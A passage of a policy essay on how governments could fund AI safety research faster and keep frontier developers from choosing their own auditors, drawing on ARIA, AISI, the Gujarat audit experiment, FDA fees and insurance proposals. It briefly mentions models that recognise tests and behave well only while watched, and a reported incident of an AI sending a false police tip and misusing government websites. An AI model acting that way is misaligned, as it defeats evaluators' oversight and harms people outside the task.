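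ARIA cancelled the programme's work on the gatekeeper in late 2025 and later dropped a planned second round of applications. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA explains that frontier models had improved faster than it projected, and that it had been wrong to think dangerous models might stay out of public hands. Ammann took over as director from David Dalrymple, who became an adviser. The programme now concentrates on the mathematical tools and on cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects.

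Those projects use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. This used to be slow. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in one well-known operating system kernel took about 27 person-years. AI can now do much of the search for proofs, and a small, separate program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI.

When ARIA invited applications for this work in May 2026, it published a timetable that can be compared with AISI's original plan for the Alignment Project.

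| Planned stage | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI cybersecurity call |
|---|---|---|
| Time to apply | 42 days | 42 days |
| Deadline to decision | 56 to 70 days | 30 days |
| Deadline to signed agreement | About 63 days | At most 58 days |

ARIA planned to decide in about half the time AISI did. Applicants wrote a single proposal of no more than five pages, and outside experts advised the programme director without having to agree. But ARIA then allowed up to four weeks for due diligence, agreeing milestones and signing, while AISI allowed one week for signatures. ARIA's planned time to award was therefore only about five days shorter than AISI's.

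The comparison is a little unfair to ARIA, because its projects average £2.75 million, about six times as much as the Alignment Project's, and larger grants need more checking. ARIA's page gives no signing dates, so ARIA may have missed its own deadline.

ARIA's legal exemption from procurement rules probably made little difference to these grants, since those rules mainly cover purchases. It may have helped more with the "red team", an outside partner that attacks each project's software to look for weaknesses, because ARIA planned to hire it under a service contract worth £2 million to £3 million.

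ARIA's larger advantage seems to be that it can change a team's targets during a project, whereas an ordinary grant might hold the team to milestones written a year earlier. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals, each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, the red team attacks the software for a week, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target with ARIA.

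Because of that flexibility, researchers can't be sure that a planned round will go ahead, though ARIA did let existing application projects run to their scheduled end. In its call, ARIA promised roughly monthly reviews of new applications after the first batch, but it later changed this to quarterly in its *Safeguarded AI* funding notice, so an applicant who just misses one batch may wait three months for the next.

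The change of direction also moved the programme closer to work that companies would pay for. Businesses already spend heavily on secure software, so public money is more likely to displace private spending here than it was with the gatekeeper. Some of the possible targets are still clearly connected to AI safety, including software that confines AI agents or protects a model's weights from theft.

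### ARIA's chair joins Anthropic

ARIA gave up outside approvals and relies on its leaders' judgement, so it matters a great deal who they are. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that its chair, Matt Clifford, intended to take a role at Anthropic. The science minister later told a parliamentary committee that in August officials agreed to let Clifford hold both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and didn't use ARIA's information to help the company (McDonald, 2026).

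The public learned about the new job on 2 September, 33 days after officials did. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that the arrangement created "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned on 6 September but agreed to stay until 6 November under stricter terms, which ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic in the meantime.

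Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reported that members of the House of Lords questioned ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, on 8 September about the agency's work with American firms. She said the benefits outweighed the risks.

None of this shows that Clifford favoured Anthropic, and ARIA's programme directors choose its projects. Parliament reacted quickly once it knew, but it didn't know for a month, and anyone who wants to check ARIA's past dealings with Anthropic can't demand its records. An agency with so few checks on its spending could at least publish its leaders' outside interests as soon as officials learn of them.

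### Taskforces and the VIP lane

A taskforce mainly shortens the time it takes to approve a programme. The prime minister or another senior minister gives an outsider one goal, a budget and direct access to the top of government. When the job is done, the taskforce closes or becomes part of a permanent organisation.

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce is the standard example of public money spent quickly. The government set it up in April 2020 and soon appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent her career investing in medicines, to lead it. A small panel of ministers could approve purchases that might otherwise have needed approval from several departments. By the end of the year the taskforce had secured access to seven vaccines, most of them before anyone knew whether they would work. The first patient outside a trial received the Pfizer vaccine on 8 December, less than eight months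 after the taskforce began.

The UK government said it modelled the Frontier AI Taskforce, announced in April 2023 with £100 million, on the Vaccine Taskforce. Seven months later the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). This is the clearest case of a government using one of these designs for AI safety, and AISI's record suggests it worked.

In April 2020 Phillips and others argued that Britain should use cheap, quick Covid tests as well as slower, more accurate ones. They did not persuade the government until July, and it then gave the job to the organisation already running the slower tests instead of a separate team. Phillips thinks this was a mistake, because it put people who had resisted the idea in charge of it. He was a leading advocate of the policy, so he may judge those who disagreed too harshly.

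Lifting the usual rules went much worse with protective equipment such as masks and gowns. In the spring of 2020 the government suspended normal competition for these contracts and opened a "VIP lane" for suppliers that ministers, members of Parliament and senior officials had recommended. According to the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, 47 of the 493 suppliers in this lane won contracts, compared with 104 of the 14,892 outside it.

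VIP lane: 47 ÷ 493 = 9.5%

ordinary lane: 104 ÷ 14,892 = 0.7%

A supplier in the VIP lane was therefore nearly 14 times as likely to win a contract. Officials might have recommended better suppliers, which would explain some of the gap. But in January 2022 the High Court ruled that the lane was unlawful because it gave some companies an advantage unrelated to the merits of their offers. The judge also thought the two companies in the case would probably have won their contracts anyway.

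The health department wrote off £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion it had spent on protective equipment in the year to March 2021. The VIP lane explains at most part of this loss. More than half of it, £4.7 billion, came from a fall in market prices after the government had bought at the peak, and many of the purchases did not go through the lane.

The Vaccine Taskforce and the VIP lane responded to the same emergency, and both skipped ordinary competition in similar ways. The Vaccine Taskforce had specialists who could compare a limited number of candidates, and every vaccine had to pass clinical trials and be approved by an independent regulator before the public received it. The VIP lane sorted offers partly by personal connections, and the department paid for some equipment before discovering that it was unsuitable. A government can probably skip an early check more safely if a reliable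 one comes later.

Alignment research has no equivalent of a medicines regulator, so a taskforce that gave a friend's laboratory £5 million for a weak theory might not discover the mistake for years. Good results also don't prove that a process was safe. The prime minister appointed Kate Bingham to chair the Vaccine Taskforce without an open competition, and her husband was a Treasury minister at the time. If the vaccines had failed, people would now cite her appointment as another example of cronyism.

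### Deciding within days

Rapid grants shorten the call for proposals, the review and usually the contract. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the biologist Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund Covid research. The application took less than half an hour, and a small group of reviewers aimed to decide within 48 hours. Later rounds took somewhat longer. The programme used more than $50 million, mostly from private donors, to make about 260 grants of $10,000 to $500,000.

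The founders later surveyed the recipients. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), they reported that 64% said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. If this is right, the money did much more than speed up research that would have happened anyway.

The survey is weak evidence, though. The funder asked its own grantees whether its grants had been useful, and those who hoped for another grant had a reason to say yes. The survey didn't include rejected applicants, some of whom may have found money elsewhere within weeks. It also couldn't show whether slower reviewers would have chosen better projects. Spring 2020 was also unusual because many laboratories had closed and their scientists were free to start something new.

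Governments can also make small grants quickly. Staff at the US National Science Foundation can approve RAPID grants of up to $200,000 for urgent research without outside reviewers. The lack of outside review makes it easier for an official to favour a friend, but the cap limits how much money is at risk in each grant.

AISI's Challenge Fund is the nearest public equivalent to Fast Grants in AI safety. When the fund opened in March 2025, the British science department, DSIT, promised to announce the successful projects within 12 weeks, which is quick for a government but much slower than Fast Grants' 48 hours. The fund's grants, of up to £200,000, are about the same size as the average Fast Grant. It also gave priority to work that wouldn't go ahead without its support, which should limit crowding out, but checking whether projects meet that condition takes time.

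A faster fund could reasonably skip some review for a three-month project that tests a new idea about model deception. If half of such projects fail, the government loses little, and researchers learn whether the ideas work while the question still matters. Skipping the same review would be a poor way to choose who receives a five-year grant.

### Handing the money to somebody else

A government can also give a large sum to an outside organisation and let it choose the projects. Officials carry out due diligence and sign a contract once, rather than for every grant. The organisation can then hire, buy and make awards under its own rules.

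The Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) argues for funding research organisations rather than individual projects. It argues that federal funders tend to avoid risk even when their job is to support innovation, and that privately managed research organisations are clearly more efficient in direct comparisons. It attributes the difference largely to the fact that the people who design the research in a private organisation often control its budget too.

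The explanation is plausible, but "clearly more efficient" may be too strong. Private organisations can choose which problems to work on, while governments are often left with work that nobody else wants. Choosing the organisation may also take a long time, because a government that makes only one award will want to be sure about it.

ARIA tried this with the gatekeeper part of Safeguarded AI. It planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. In the first phase, ARIA would fund up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. It then cancelled the award as part of its change of direction. A large block grant takes so long to prepare that the reason for it may disappear before the award is made. But if ARIA had signed a year earlier, it might now be paying for a plan it no longer believed in.

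A fixed term can limit that risk. Philanthropists set up the Lean Focused Research Organization in 2023 to spend five years improving Lean, a programming language in which computers can check proofs. Its small team builds one tool that many researchers need, and doesn't have to apply for a new grant every year. Governments could fund a similar organisation to build and maintain tests of AI models, since good tests take years of steady work and lead to few publications.

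The Alignment Project is a partial example of delegation. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and several philanthropies among its backers at its launch in July 2025. Researchers could get grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon. The funders could support alignment research through AISI's competition without each running their own. But they kept their own scoring criteria, and some kept their own contract terms, so they gave up less control than full delegation requires and probably saved less time.

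Under this design, taxpayers can no longer follow individual funding decisions. Ministers can tell Parliament that an independent body made the decision, and that body may not have to explain it to anyone. The risk is greater in AI safety because many expert organisations take money or computing credits from frontier developers. A government that delegates its budget should require the grant-maker to publish every award and conflict of interest.

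### Paying for results

A funder offering a prize announces a goal and pays whoever reaches it, so it doesn't have to predict who will succeed. The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* explicitly allows ARIA to award prizes.

DARPA offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert. No entrant got further than about seven miles. The next year it offered $2 million, and five vehicles finished the course. The prize worked partly because anyone could see whether a car had crossed the desert.

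Prizes remove most of the review before the work starts, but they make the problem of payment in arrears much worse. If an attempt costs a team £600,000 and has a one in five chance of winning,

smallest worthwhile prize = 600,000 ÷ 0.2 = £3 million

Even with a £3 million prize, the team has to find £600,000 first and will probably never get it back. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a four-person non-profit couldn't.

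An advance purchase commitment is similar, except that the funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers could invest in factories because they knew somebody would pay for the doses. The Vaccine Taskforce went further and paid some of the money upfront, so it took on the risk that a vaccine would fail.

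Success in alignment is much harder to define. If a government offered £10 million for a training method that stops models from deceiving people, it would need a test for deception, and contestants would design their methods to pass it. A model that has learned to recognise the test might pass it and still deceive people elsewhere. A stricter test might help, but researchers who knew how to write a perfect one would already have solved much of the problem.

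Even ARIA's cybersecurity projects have a version of this difficulty, although a computer can check their proofs. ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete and that the researchers may have overlooked a method of attack. It therefore pays a red team to look for failures that the proofs don't cover. A prize for secure software could work if the winning software had to have a valid proof and also withstand determined attackers.

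For less clearly defined problems, a funder can reward promising ideas instead of solutions. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ways to extract the information a model has learned. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Such a contest is a cheap way to find new researchers, but it again requires expert review, in this case of all 197 proposals, and the problem remained unsolved.

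In an essay on alignment funding, Fox mentions tax credits as one option. Credits would reimburse companies for money already spent, without a competition or grant agreement, but officials would have to decide which spending counts as alignment research and which is ordinary product development.

### Budgets that last longer than a year

Multi-year budgets address the delay before any programme starts. They also let a funder announce its next round in advance, so a small team can keep its staff between grants. O'Brien and colleagues suggest two- to five-year programmes for protecting AI systems from theft and tampering.

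ARIA has unusual legal protection. Ministers can't abolish it by regulation until February 2032, ten years after the law passed. Both houses of Parliament would have to approve such a regulation, though Phillips describes the closure as a matter of signing a piece of paper. A future Parliament could close ARIA sooner by passing a new law.

The law doesn't protect ARIA's budget, however. The government funds ARIA through a grant, and ministers can attach conditions to it. They could keep ARIA open but give it very little to spend. Phillips already thinks its budget is too small for such a broad remit, and worries that in 2032 nobody will be able to tell whether the idea was bad or ARIA just funded too few projects.

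An endowment would offer stronger protection. The government would pay a large sum once, and the body would live on the investment returns. If it could safely spend 4% of the fund each year, then AISI's present budget would need

66 ÷ 0.04 = £1,650 million

That is more than four and a half times the £360 million total backing reported by The New York Times. The American centre would need about $375 million to spend $15 million a year. Either government could afford this, but the Treasury or Congress would have to give up control of the money permanently, which neither likes to do.

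Nesta, a British innovation body, is a precedent for endowing an AI tester. Parliament created it in 1998 with an endowment from the National Lottery, and it later became an independent charity. An endowed AI tester could publish an unwelcome report without worrying about next year's budget. But the same independence would make it hard for politicians to intervene if the tester became lazy or came to serve the companies it tested. Parliament could reduce this risk by making the endowment expire after ten or fifteen years unless members voted to continue it.

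The largest proposal is a Global Alignment Fund. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, estimated that the world was spending less than $400 million a year on alignment. He suggested that 11 countries with AI safety institutes, or plans for one, each add 1% of their government research budgets. Together their economies were worth about $60 trillion a year. If they spent 3% of that on research, a plausible average, and governments paid for a fifth of it, the extra money would be

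60 trillion × 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.01 = $3.6 billion a year

Fox calculated that total spending would rise about tenfold. He left open whether the countries should pool the money or spend it separately. Pooling would probably be slower, because 11 legislatures would have to agree on the rules before anyone received a grant. The field also probably couldn't absorb ten times as much money in a year or two, because so few people can supervise this research. But Fox makes a good point that if governments made a serious effort and alignment still proved too hard, they would have learned something important about whether to let development continue.

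### Where faster designs would help most

The designs can be ranked by how early they act in the funding process, from the budget to the final payment.

| Rank | Design | Main stage it shortens | What the public gives up | Use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multi-year or endowed budget | Budget authority | Yearly control by the legislature | AISI has multi-year commitments. Endowments and a global fund are only ideas |
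| 2 | Taskforce | Programme approval | Scrutiny by other departments, and often open competition | Tried in 2023, and became AISI |
| 3 | DARPA-style agency | Programme approval and review | Committee review and, at ARIA, freedom of information | Tried through Safeguarded AI |
| 4 | Rapid grants | Call and review | Detailed comparison of applicants | AISI tried a 12-week version |
| 5 | Delegated funding | Due diligence and contracts for each project | Direct control over awards | ARIA planned a block grant and cancelled it. The Alignment Project is a partial example |
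| 6 | Prizes and purchase commitments | Review before the work starts | Control over who does the work and how | Private prizes tried. Public purchase commitments are only an idea |

The designs would probably save time for AI safety in roughly the same order. ARIA halved the planned time for decisions but expected to sign agreements only about five days sooner than AISI. Faster review would do little about the months that Westgarth's nine approvals could take, or about a missing budget, which can delay a project indefinitely.

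Prizes rank last because most researchers would have to wait longer for their money, even though the funder could announce a competition quickly. They may still be the best choice for a narrow problem with a reliable test.

A government could start cheaply by giving AISI a separate three-year grants budget and letting it publish the dates of each round in advance. Ministers could no longer move that money elsewhere in the second year, but researchers whose Alignment Project grants end in February 2027 would know whether they could apply for another round.

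## Designs that keep developers from choosing their own judge

Public money can arrive quickly and still leave developers choosing who assesses their safety. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can get a lenient report without bribing anyone, because auditors who want repeat business know it can hire a different firm next year. Sponsored drug trials and METR's agreements with Anthropic raise the same worry, but an experiment with factories in India can also show what happens when somebody else chooses and pays the assessor.

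### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories likely to cause heavy pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. The state regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

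Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 factories in 2009 and 2010 and randomly chose about half to follow new rules.

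| Change | What it was meant to do |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random | Stop factories from shopping for a lenient auditor |
| A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees | Cover the real cost, whatever the auditor reported |
| Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning | Expose false reports |
| In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Make accuracy pay |

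The new rules cut the share of audits that falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit from 29% to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This suggests that the main problem was how factories hired and paid auditors, rather than a shortage of honest auditors.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit.

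The researchers also tried sending more government inspectors, as described in a separate report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Retired officials roughly doubled the number of inspections, from two a year to four. The inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. A modest effect is still possible, because the estimate was about half the size of the one for the new audit rules. The researchers attributed the result to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

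### What carries over to AI

The old Gujarat system suggests that licensing AI auditors may not be enough if developers can still choose among them. Gujarat certified its auditors, limited how long they could serve one client and threatened to decertify dishonest ones, but more than a quarter of its audits were still false.

Random checks should carry over too. If a government repeats a fifth of all audits and always detects a false one, an auditor gains from lying only if

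value of the false report > 0.2 × value of keeping the licence

If an auditor's licence is worth $50 million in future fees, a developer would have to offer more than $10 million for a false report. This would be a strong deterrent and would cost far less than repeating every audit.

Checks like these work much better for some AI tests than for others. If an auditor reports that a chatbot's safeguards held and a second team breaks through them in six hours, the first audit was probably careless. But two honest assessors can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive people, and no instrument exists to show which of them is right. Auditors paid a bonus for agreeing with the second team might learn to guess its opinion.

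Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and more than 30 audit firms, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models and few outsiders can test them properly. Random assignment might therefore mean picking between two firms. A new auditor would need months to learn a developer's systems and might then take that knowledge to a rival developer.

In both systems the factories knew when auditors were coming, so they could run their filters only on that day. A model that recognises a test could similarly behave well only during the test, and better incentives for auditors won't prevent this.

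Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. They also introduced most of their changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment, or only the central pool, couldn't count on the same result.

### Drug-review fees

Industry can pay for its own oversight without choosing who does it. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies a fee for reviewing a new drug. The fee is now more than $4 million for a full application. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and in return agreed to deadlines. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's auditors.

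A drug company pays the FDA's review fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, and it can't take the application to a more lenient agency. The arrangement also protects public funding, because the FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level. Without a similar rule, a finance ministry might respond to a levy on AI developers by cutting AISI's budget.

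The deadlines may have reduced drug safety. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Manufacturers had to withdraw some of these drugs and add severe warnings to others. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter's group found a similar pattern in a larger study in 2012. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which could explain part of the pattern.

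An AI tester with a 30-day limit could face the same pressure. A deadline for publishing the tester's findings, including a list of unfinished tests, would be safer than a deadline for declaring the model safe.

Industry can also gain influence through fees. Congress has to renew the FDA's drug fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies beforehand. This lets the companies together help decide how quickly the agency must work, although no single company can punish the agency for rejecting its drug.

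### The levy that pays for audit oversight

In American financial auditing, the overseer is funded separately from the auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. A compulsory levy, which rises with a company's market value, pays for most of the board's budget of about $400 million, so a company can't withhold its share because it dislikes an inspection.

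But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, argued for making companies change auditors regularly. Congress didn't adopt the idea. The board found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. It picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, more than 20 years of well-funded oversight haven't made the audits reliably good.

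The levy hasn't protected the board's leaders either. The commission removed one chair in 2021, and another left at its request in 2025. An AI levy would make it harder to underfund a tester, but a government could still replace the tester's director.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The AI proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), under which a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Developers who opted in would pay fees to support the system, so an auditor wouldn't depend on the goodwill of the company it was examining.

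The clearinghouse's main weakness is that developers could decline to join. A careful company would improve its reputation by joining, but a company with something to hide could stay out. Customers might become suspicious of a developer that refused, but only if most of its rivals had joined. Congress could fix this by making the fees compulsory, or by buying AI only from companies that take part.

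Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit. Independent management would also ease the competition-law concerns that arise when rivals pool their money. The fund would support only assessors with good security and a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems.

Industry would help write those requirements, along with academics and non-profits. Developers know a lot about testing, so ignoring them would be foolish. But a company that can no longer choose its auditor might instead try to influence the list of approved tests, which could benefit it more than choosing the auditor would.

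### Licensed auditors in the draft federal law

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft, would have the director of the American testing centre license independent verification organisations. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding sources and explain how their methods would keep up with the technology.

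Companies would have to hire an auditor if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They would need an audit within a year of the law passing and another every six months. Auditors would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, which is far more than AISI can demand. They would have to report any important limits on that access, so a developer couldn't secretly keep them away from an embarrassing project.

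Each developer would still hire its own auditor, though, much as the factories in Gujarat did. To limit the damage, the draft would require the director to revoke the licence of an auditor who verified models that turn out not to meet the standard. This is a good incentive if somebody checks the auditors' work. The centre could pay for random checks like those in Gujarat with part of the larger budget it would have under the draft.

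The standard itself is also a problem. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which includes the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Suppose a model is likely to bring benefits worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion:

expected harm = 0.01 × 5,000 billion = $50 billion

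The model would pass, even if a cheap safeguard could have halved the risk. An optimistic developer could also justify almost anything by predicting that its model will cure cancer. An auditor who is good at finding weaknesses in a model may have no special ability to estimate its economic benefits.

Auditors would send their reports to the director, but developers wouldn't have to follow the recommendations. A bad report could still have consequences if officials used other powers, such as export controls, but developers couldn't predict whether they would. The director would also remain exposed to the political pressure that the centre faced in 2026, so auditors who were independent of developers would still depend for their licences on someone the White House could remove.

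### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois has gone further than Congress. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had passed such a requirement. Developers will presumably hire the auditors themselves, since most audit laws work that way, so the quality of the audits will depend heavily on how strictly the state defines independence.

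The first audits are due at least 17 months after the signing. If models' hacking abilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they would grow about twelvefold in that time:

2^(17 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 12

They would grow about sixfold between one annual audit and the next, so a yearly audit is a poor way to decide whether a new model is dangerous. It is better suited to checking things that change more slowly, such as whether a company follows its own safety rules and protects its models from theft.

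Congress could also prevent the audits before they begin, because the federal draft would override some state laws on AI development. Transformer reported that this provision was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

### Compulsory insurance

An auditor who wrongly approves a model might lose a client or a licence, but an insurer who makes the same mistake might have to pay for the resulting disaster. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory insurance could therefore make frontier developers more careful.

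Suppose a developer with assets of £2 billion has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing £10 billion of damage. A safeguard costing £5 million a year would halve that chance. The developer can't lose more than it owns, so without insurance its yearly saving is

2,000 million × (1/500 − 1/1,000) = £2 million

The developer would skip the £5 million safeguard. If the law made it insure against the full £10 billion, and its insurer set a fair price, the safeguard would cut its premium from £20 million to £10 million, a net saving of £5 million.

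This works only if the insurer knows about the safeguard and can estimate its effect. Otherwise the premium stays the same, and the developer can take more risks because somebody else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. AI insurers would also have no record of past catastrophes to base prices on.

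Trout would require developers to insure only against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. One specialised insurer would cover the few largest developers, ideally as a mutual owned by those developers. Each developer would then help to pay for its rivals' disasters, so each would have a reason to want strict checks on the others. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned alone, because the developer would then be judging itself.

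A mutual would also have a conflict of interest, since all its owners would want low premiums. And if a disaster cost more than the insurer could pay, the victims would bear the rest. Insurance is probably most useful for accidents too large for one developer to pay for but small enough for several to cover together. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from the idea but didn't fund the research.

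### Amodei's plan

In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

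Evaluators inside a company could watch how it trains its models, which AISI can't do. The waiting period would also give outside testers time to test the models. AISI took at most seven weeks to report on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, so even the shorter waiting period would have been long enough.

Unlike most of the other proposals, the power to block training would give a bad finding serious consequences. But after the 2026 export controls, it is reasonable to worry that a president's advisers would use this power for reasons unrelated to safety. Requiring the evaluators' findings to be published alongside any order would make such use easier to spot.

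The evaluators' independence would also depend heavily on who employed them. People who work beside a developer's staff every day will probably make friends with them, and if the developer also paid their salaries, they would have little reason to raise problems. American nuclear regulation offers a better precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission places its own inspectors at every power plant and normally moves them after seven years. Plants don't choose their inspectors, although industry fees cover most of the commission's budget.

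### Self-regulation

Voluntary self-regulation is the main alternative to all these designs, and it already exists in the United States. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) more bluntly sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

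The accord's great advantage is speed. The companies could start hiring auditors the next day, while Illinois's first audits are more than a year away and the federal draft may never pass. Companies can also rewrite a voluntary standard as soon as a new danger appears, without waiting for legislators to agree.

The accord calls for outside assessors but doesn't define who qualifies, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or limit the audit to risks it had already fixed. A rival that paid for a thorough audit would get the same credit. The gap is real, although Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who can perform them.

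The accord would have a committee of independent board members oversee each company's response to the findings. That might help when managers want to hide a problem, since directors can overrule them. But directors have a duty to shareholders, and they don't represent the people outside the company who would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and misused government websites, the White House told developers to report security incidents and repair any harm. VandeHei and Allen reported that officials called this "not optional". Such a demand works only if companies expect a penalty for ignoring it, and the accord itself provides none.

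### What a levy would raise

A compulsory levy could pay for a clearinghouse, random checks on auditors or a larger public tester. The draft federal law defines large developers by their revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. On the same basis, a 0.1% levy in 2026 would apply to revenue from 2025.

| Developer | Revenue in 2025 | Levy at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind's parent) | $403 billion | $403 million |
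| Meta | $201 billion | $201 million |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion | $13 million |
| Anthropic | About $5 billion | $5 million |
| Total | $622 billion | $622 million |

The figures for Alphabet and Meta come from their audited accounts, while those for OpenAI and Anthropic are rougher and come from press reports. The total would be about seven times AISI's yearly budget and more than 40 times what the American centre has this year.

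However, 97% of the money would come from Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their revenue from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay only $18 million between them, slightly more than the American centre's budget and about a fifth of AISI's. Both companies have grown very quickly since 2025, and every extra $10 billion of revenue would add $10 million to the total.

A levy on total revenue is cruder than one on AI revenue but much harder to avoid. If only AI revenue counted, officials would have to decide how much of the income from an advertisement beside an AI-written search result to include, and the companies would have a strong incentive to argue for a low share. Alphabet could fairly complain about paying an AI levy on its advertising, but a 0.1% charge is too small to affect any of these companies' plans.

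### Competition among lenient auditors

Supporters of independent verification organisations expect competition to improve them. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes a version in which the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and developers opt in (*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*). Fathom predicts "a race to the top" in the quality of testing (*Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*).

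The auditors in Gujarat competed too, and the price of an audit fell below the cost of taking the measurements. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Competition among auditors can make audits stricter or more lenient, depending on what the customer wants. A developer may want an easy pass, whereas an insurer who would have to pay for a disaster wants an accurate audit. Fathom could be right if a neutral body or an insurer chose the auditors, but the Gujarat evidence is a good reason to expect leniency if developers choose them.

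Legal protection would make lenient audits more dangerous. Fathom suggests that developers who take part could get some protection from lawsuits. In the earlier example of underinvestment, a precaution cost a company 10 and prevented harm of 30. A company liable for half the harm would take the precaution because doing so would save it 15. If passing an audit reduced its share to a fifth, it would save only 6 and would skip the precaution unless the auditor required it.

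The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A government could reduce that risk by withholding legal protection until random checks show that the audits are reliable.

### Small developers and regulatory capture

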